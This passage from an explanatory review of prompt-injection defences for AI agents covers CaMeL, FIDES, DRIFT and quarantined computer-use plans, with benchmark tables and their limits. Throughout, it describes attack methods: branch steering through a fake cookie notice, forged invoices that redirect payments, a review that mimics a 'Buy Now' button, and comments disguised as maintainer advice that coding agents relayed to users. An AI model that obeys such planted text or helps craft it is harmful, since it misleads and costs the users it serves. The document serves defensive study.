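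Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on all four parts of AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a fixed attack. To separate the effect of the policies from the effect of hiding data, they also applied the policies to an ordinary agent, which reads everything and loses permission to act once it reads untrusted text.

| Type of task | No defence | Policies on an ordinary agent | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
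| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

According to the paper's summary, FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner. That figure compares the last two columns, which average about 42% and 50%. An undefended agent averages 84%, so the protection lowers task completion by about 34 percentage points. A stronger planner reduces this loss. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

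Attacks succeeded 152 times against the undefended agent and 21 times against FIDES with its policies switched off. With the policies on, none succeeded, although the benchmark's automatic checker counted three. The policies, rather than hiding the text, therefore provided most of the protection against the remaining attacks. Without policy enforcement, the planner can open a variable and read the hidden text.

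The perfect score also depended on labels that a real operator would not have. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would be. In one of their cases, for example, a user asked the agent to change a password if any bank transaction looked suspicious. The agent looked at the amounts and dates, which were labelled trusted, and changed the password because one amount was high. This broke no rule, but in a real bank account a stranger can choose the amount of a payment he sends.

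### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

A fixed plan works best when the agent can foresee every step, as when it pays a named bill by reading the file and sending the money. If the task is to carry out everything on a to-do list, however, the agent has to read the list before it knows which tools it needs.

Researchers disagree about how many AgentDojo tasks are of this kind. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count 6 of the 97 as needing a new plan along the way. Based on percentages from Costa and colleagues, about 20 require the planner to observe a tool's result. The definitions differ because a plan with branches can handle some tasks in which the next step depends on earlier results. On either count, AgentDojo contains few such tasks outside banking and Slack, which makes defences that fix the plan early look better than they are.

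AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and all of them require the agent to change its plan. They average about seven steps, twice as many as in AgentDojo. Each contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. A defence that ignores every instruction in retrieved text will fail these tasks. The table shows results with GPT-4o and a fixed attack.

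| Defence | How it limits the agent | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limits | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Tool Filter | Removes tools that seem unnecessary at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the program in advance | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | Updates the list of permitted tool calls | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans in advance, then has a model judge departures | 30.0% | 0.8% |

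CaMeL also completed no tasks with the three other models in the main comparison. Its attack success rate of zero is therefore weak evidence of security, since an agent that cannot finish tasks has few opportunities to do harm. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to CaMeL's fixed program. Missing policies could be another cause, since Ma and colleagues chose not to run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would need extensive policies for each set of tasks.

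DRIFT did best because it can depart from its plan, but attackers can try to exploit that flexibility by fooling the language model that judges whether a new instruction conflicts with the user's task. When Ma and colleagues revised their attacks, the success rate against DRIFT on AgentDyn rose from 3.6% to 7.7% with GPT-4o-mini. Hao Li led the work on both AgentDyn and DRIFT.

The open-ended tasks that quarantine handles worst are also the ones where other defences are weakest. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had left open. When the PIGuard classifier protected GPT-4o-mini, 17.3% of attacks succeeded on tasks the user had fully specified, compared with 54.2% on tasks where the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. An operator who used quarantine for simple tasks and a classifier for the rest would therefore still be vulnerable on the open-ended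 ones.

### Plans for using a computer screen

An agent that operates a computer through its screen normally looks at the screen before every click, but a quarantined planner is not allowed to do this. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) worked around this restriction by having the planner write a program in advance, with branches for many possible screens. The program uses a quarantined vision model to describe the screen, checks the description for an expected condition, such as a visible cookie notice, and follows the matching branch.

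These programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo, and roughly half of their steps were fallbacks that never ran.

Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, and report that it retained up to 57% of the performance of a leading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 109 tasks Claude could do without quarantine, the quarantined version solved 57% at least once in five attempts and 28% on the first attempt. The higher figure applies only if someone can pick out the successful attempt, which may be reasonable to assume for formatting a document but not for placing an order.

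The paper also reports a 19% improvement for UI-TARS, a small open model, but that gain required up to three attempts and a plan from a more capable model. On the first attempt, the quarantined version solved 51 of the 339 automatically graded tasks, compared with 60 for UI-TARS alone.

Token use depended heavily on the design. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version modelled on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the whole history back to the planner at every step.

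A plan with many branches gives an attacker more ways to redirect the agent without making it leave the plan, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one test, they put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step for closing cookie notices, so the vision model found the fake one, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's website, taking only actions that were in the plan. Comparing the screen with the page's code caught the trick in simple image advertisements but missed it in interactive ones. A second vision model could not reliably tell fake notices from real ones without raising many false alarms.

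The researchers left out CaMeL's policies because applying a policy requires knowing what an action means. That is clear for "send this email to this address", but "click at this point" could close a notice or buy a printer.

### False data inside a correct plan

Quarantine protects the printer order against planted instructions but much less against false claims. Suppose a rival's printer costs $260 and has an honest rating of 8.9 out of 10, while the seller's costs $280 and has an honest rating of 6.1. The seller's page claims that an independent laboratory rated his printer 9.6. The reader correctly copies 9.6 into its table, the interpreter correctly picks the highest rating, and the agent orders the seller's printer. The order also passes the policy because it uses the manager's address and the price is under her limit.

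The operator could forbid orders that depend on untrusted data, but this would also block the legitimate order, because every rating came from the web. He could instead accept ratings only from named review sites. That would stop the seller's false claim unless the seller got it onto one of those sites, but the agent would again depend on a trust score.

A fixed plan may do better against a planted criterion. If the planner defines "best" as the highest rating and the lowest cost per page before reading anything, a buying guide that praises "humidity tolerance" cannot add that criterion to the comparison. But if the program leaves the choice of the best printer to the reader, the seller can influence which criteria the reader uses. The stricter plan also prevents the agent from learning about useful criteria that the planner left out. No published test has tried the agenda seeding attack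 on CaMeL or FIDES, so this advantage remains a prediction.

The same weakness exists for payments. *SPA* gives the example of an agent that makes the transfer the user asked for, but to an account number supplied by an attacker. Ma and colleagues did this against PIGuard with a forged bill that read like an ordinary invoice and contained no obvious command. The agent paid the attacker and reported the bill as settled. CaMeL can block this by refusing any recipient that comes from a document, but when a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the genuine recipient is usually in the document too.

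Choi and colleagues tested recent agent defences against planted instructions and against false data that poses as trusted data. Planted instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases, while false data succeeded in up to 50%. They judged that neither fixing the plan in advance nor separating the models would prevent data attacks, and that tracking where data came from could do so only with detailed policies. For example, a policy could take a sender's address only from the field that the email service fills in, never from the message text.

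### Leaks between quarantined agents

Some companies divide work among several agents, each of which may have its own planner and reader. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) finds that putting CaMeL around each agent separately is not quite enough. A few attacks still succeeded. In each case, untrusted text from one agent ended up in the request it wrote for the next agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted.

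In one task, the user wanted two colleagues to receive feedback on their websites, but one site contained an instruction to send someone else a malicious link. An agent that quotes the site in its request also passes on the instruction. The researchers prevented this by giving the agents separate channels for instructions and data, and no attack then succeeded. However, the fixed plans and limits on communication caused some harmless tasks to fail.

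### Partial quarantine and user confirmation

Agents that browse the web or write code usually have one model that both reads pages and chooses actions. Developers can still restrict what that model may do, which doesn't guarantee that the agent keeps its goal, but each restriction can reduce the harm a hijacked agent does.

One option is to limit the websites an agent may visit. If the manager's agent can open only three approved shops, a planted instruction cannot send it to a fraudulent one, but the agent can still encounter the seller's text in an approved shop's reviews. Logged-out browsing goes further by keeping the agent away from the user's accounts and saved payment details. A logged-out agent is well suited to comparing printers, but the manager has to place the order herself.

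A developer can also restrict outgoing links. Loading images only from approved addresses blocks the direct route that EchoLeak used to get data out of Microsoft's Copilot, provided no approved service forwards the data elsewhere. Costa and colleagues used a similar rule in their tests, where an agent that had read untrusted text could still send some Slack messages if they contained no web addresses.

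The most familiar restriction is to ask the user for confirmation before an important action. Choi and colleagues found that this failed in several commercial products. In one attack, a product review imitated an entry in the list of buttons that a browsing agent reads. While trying to open more reviews, the agent clicked "Buy Now". Claude in Chrome asked for confirmation before clicking, but didn't tell the user what it would click or why. The attack also worked on Google's Antigravity and the open-source agent Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, which gave buttons random labels that an attacker could not predict.

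A limit on websites would not have stopped this attack, because the review and the button were on the same site.

More detailed messages did not solve the problem. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI asked for approval before running a command and explained their reasons. In these attacks, a stranger had disguised a comment as advice from a project's maintainer, so the agents told the user that the maintainer had recommended the command. A user who read the explanation carefully would have had more reason to approve. She could have discovered the deception only by checking the original page. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

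Users may also stop reading the messages. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people approve requests out of habit. Suppose the manager gets 20 requests on each of 250 working days, and one of the 5,000 is malicious. She would be right to approve the other 4,999, and would have little practice at recognising the malicious one. In AgentDyn, agents stopped for confirmation so often that Li and colleagues told them to finish their tasks without asking.

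Approving steps one by one can also hide their combined effect. Kurakin and colleagues cite the example of listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals. Each step is routine for an administrator, but together they amount to a ransomware attack.

A quarantined agent could ask a better question because it has a complete plan and a record of where each value came from. Foerster and colleagues suggest letting users inspect and approve the plan before it runs. For the printer, the manager could approve the plan once and then receive a single request before payment, with a note that the winning rating of 9.6 appears only on the seller's own website. The note would come from the interpreter's records, which the seller's text cannot change, rather than from the model that read the page.
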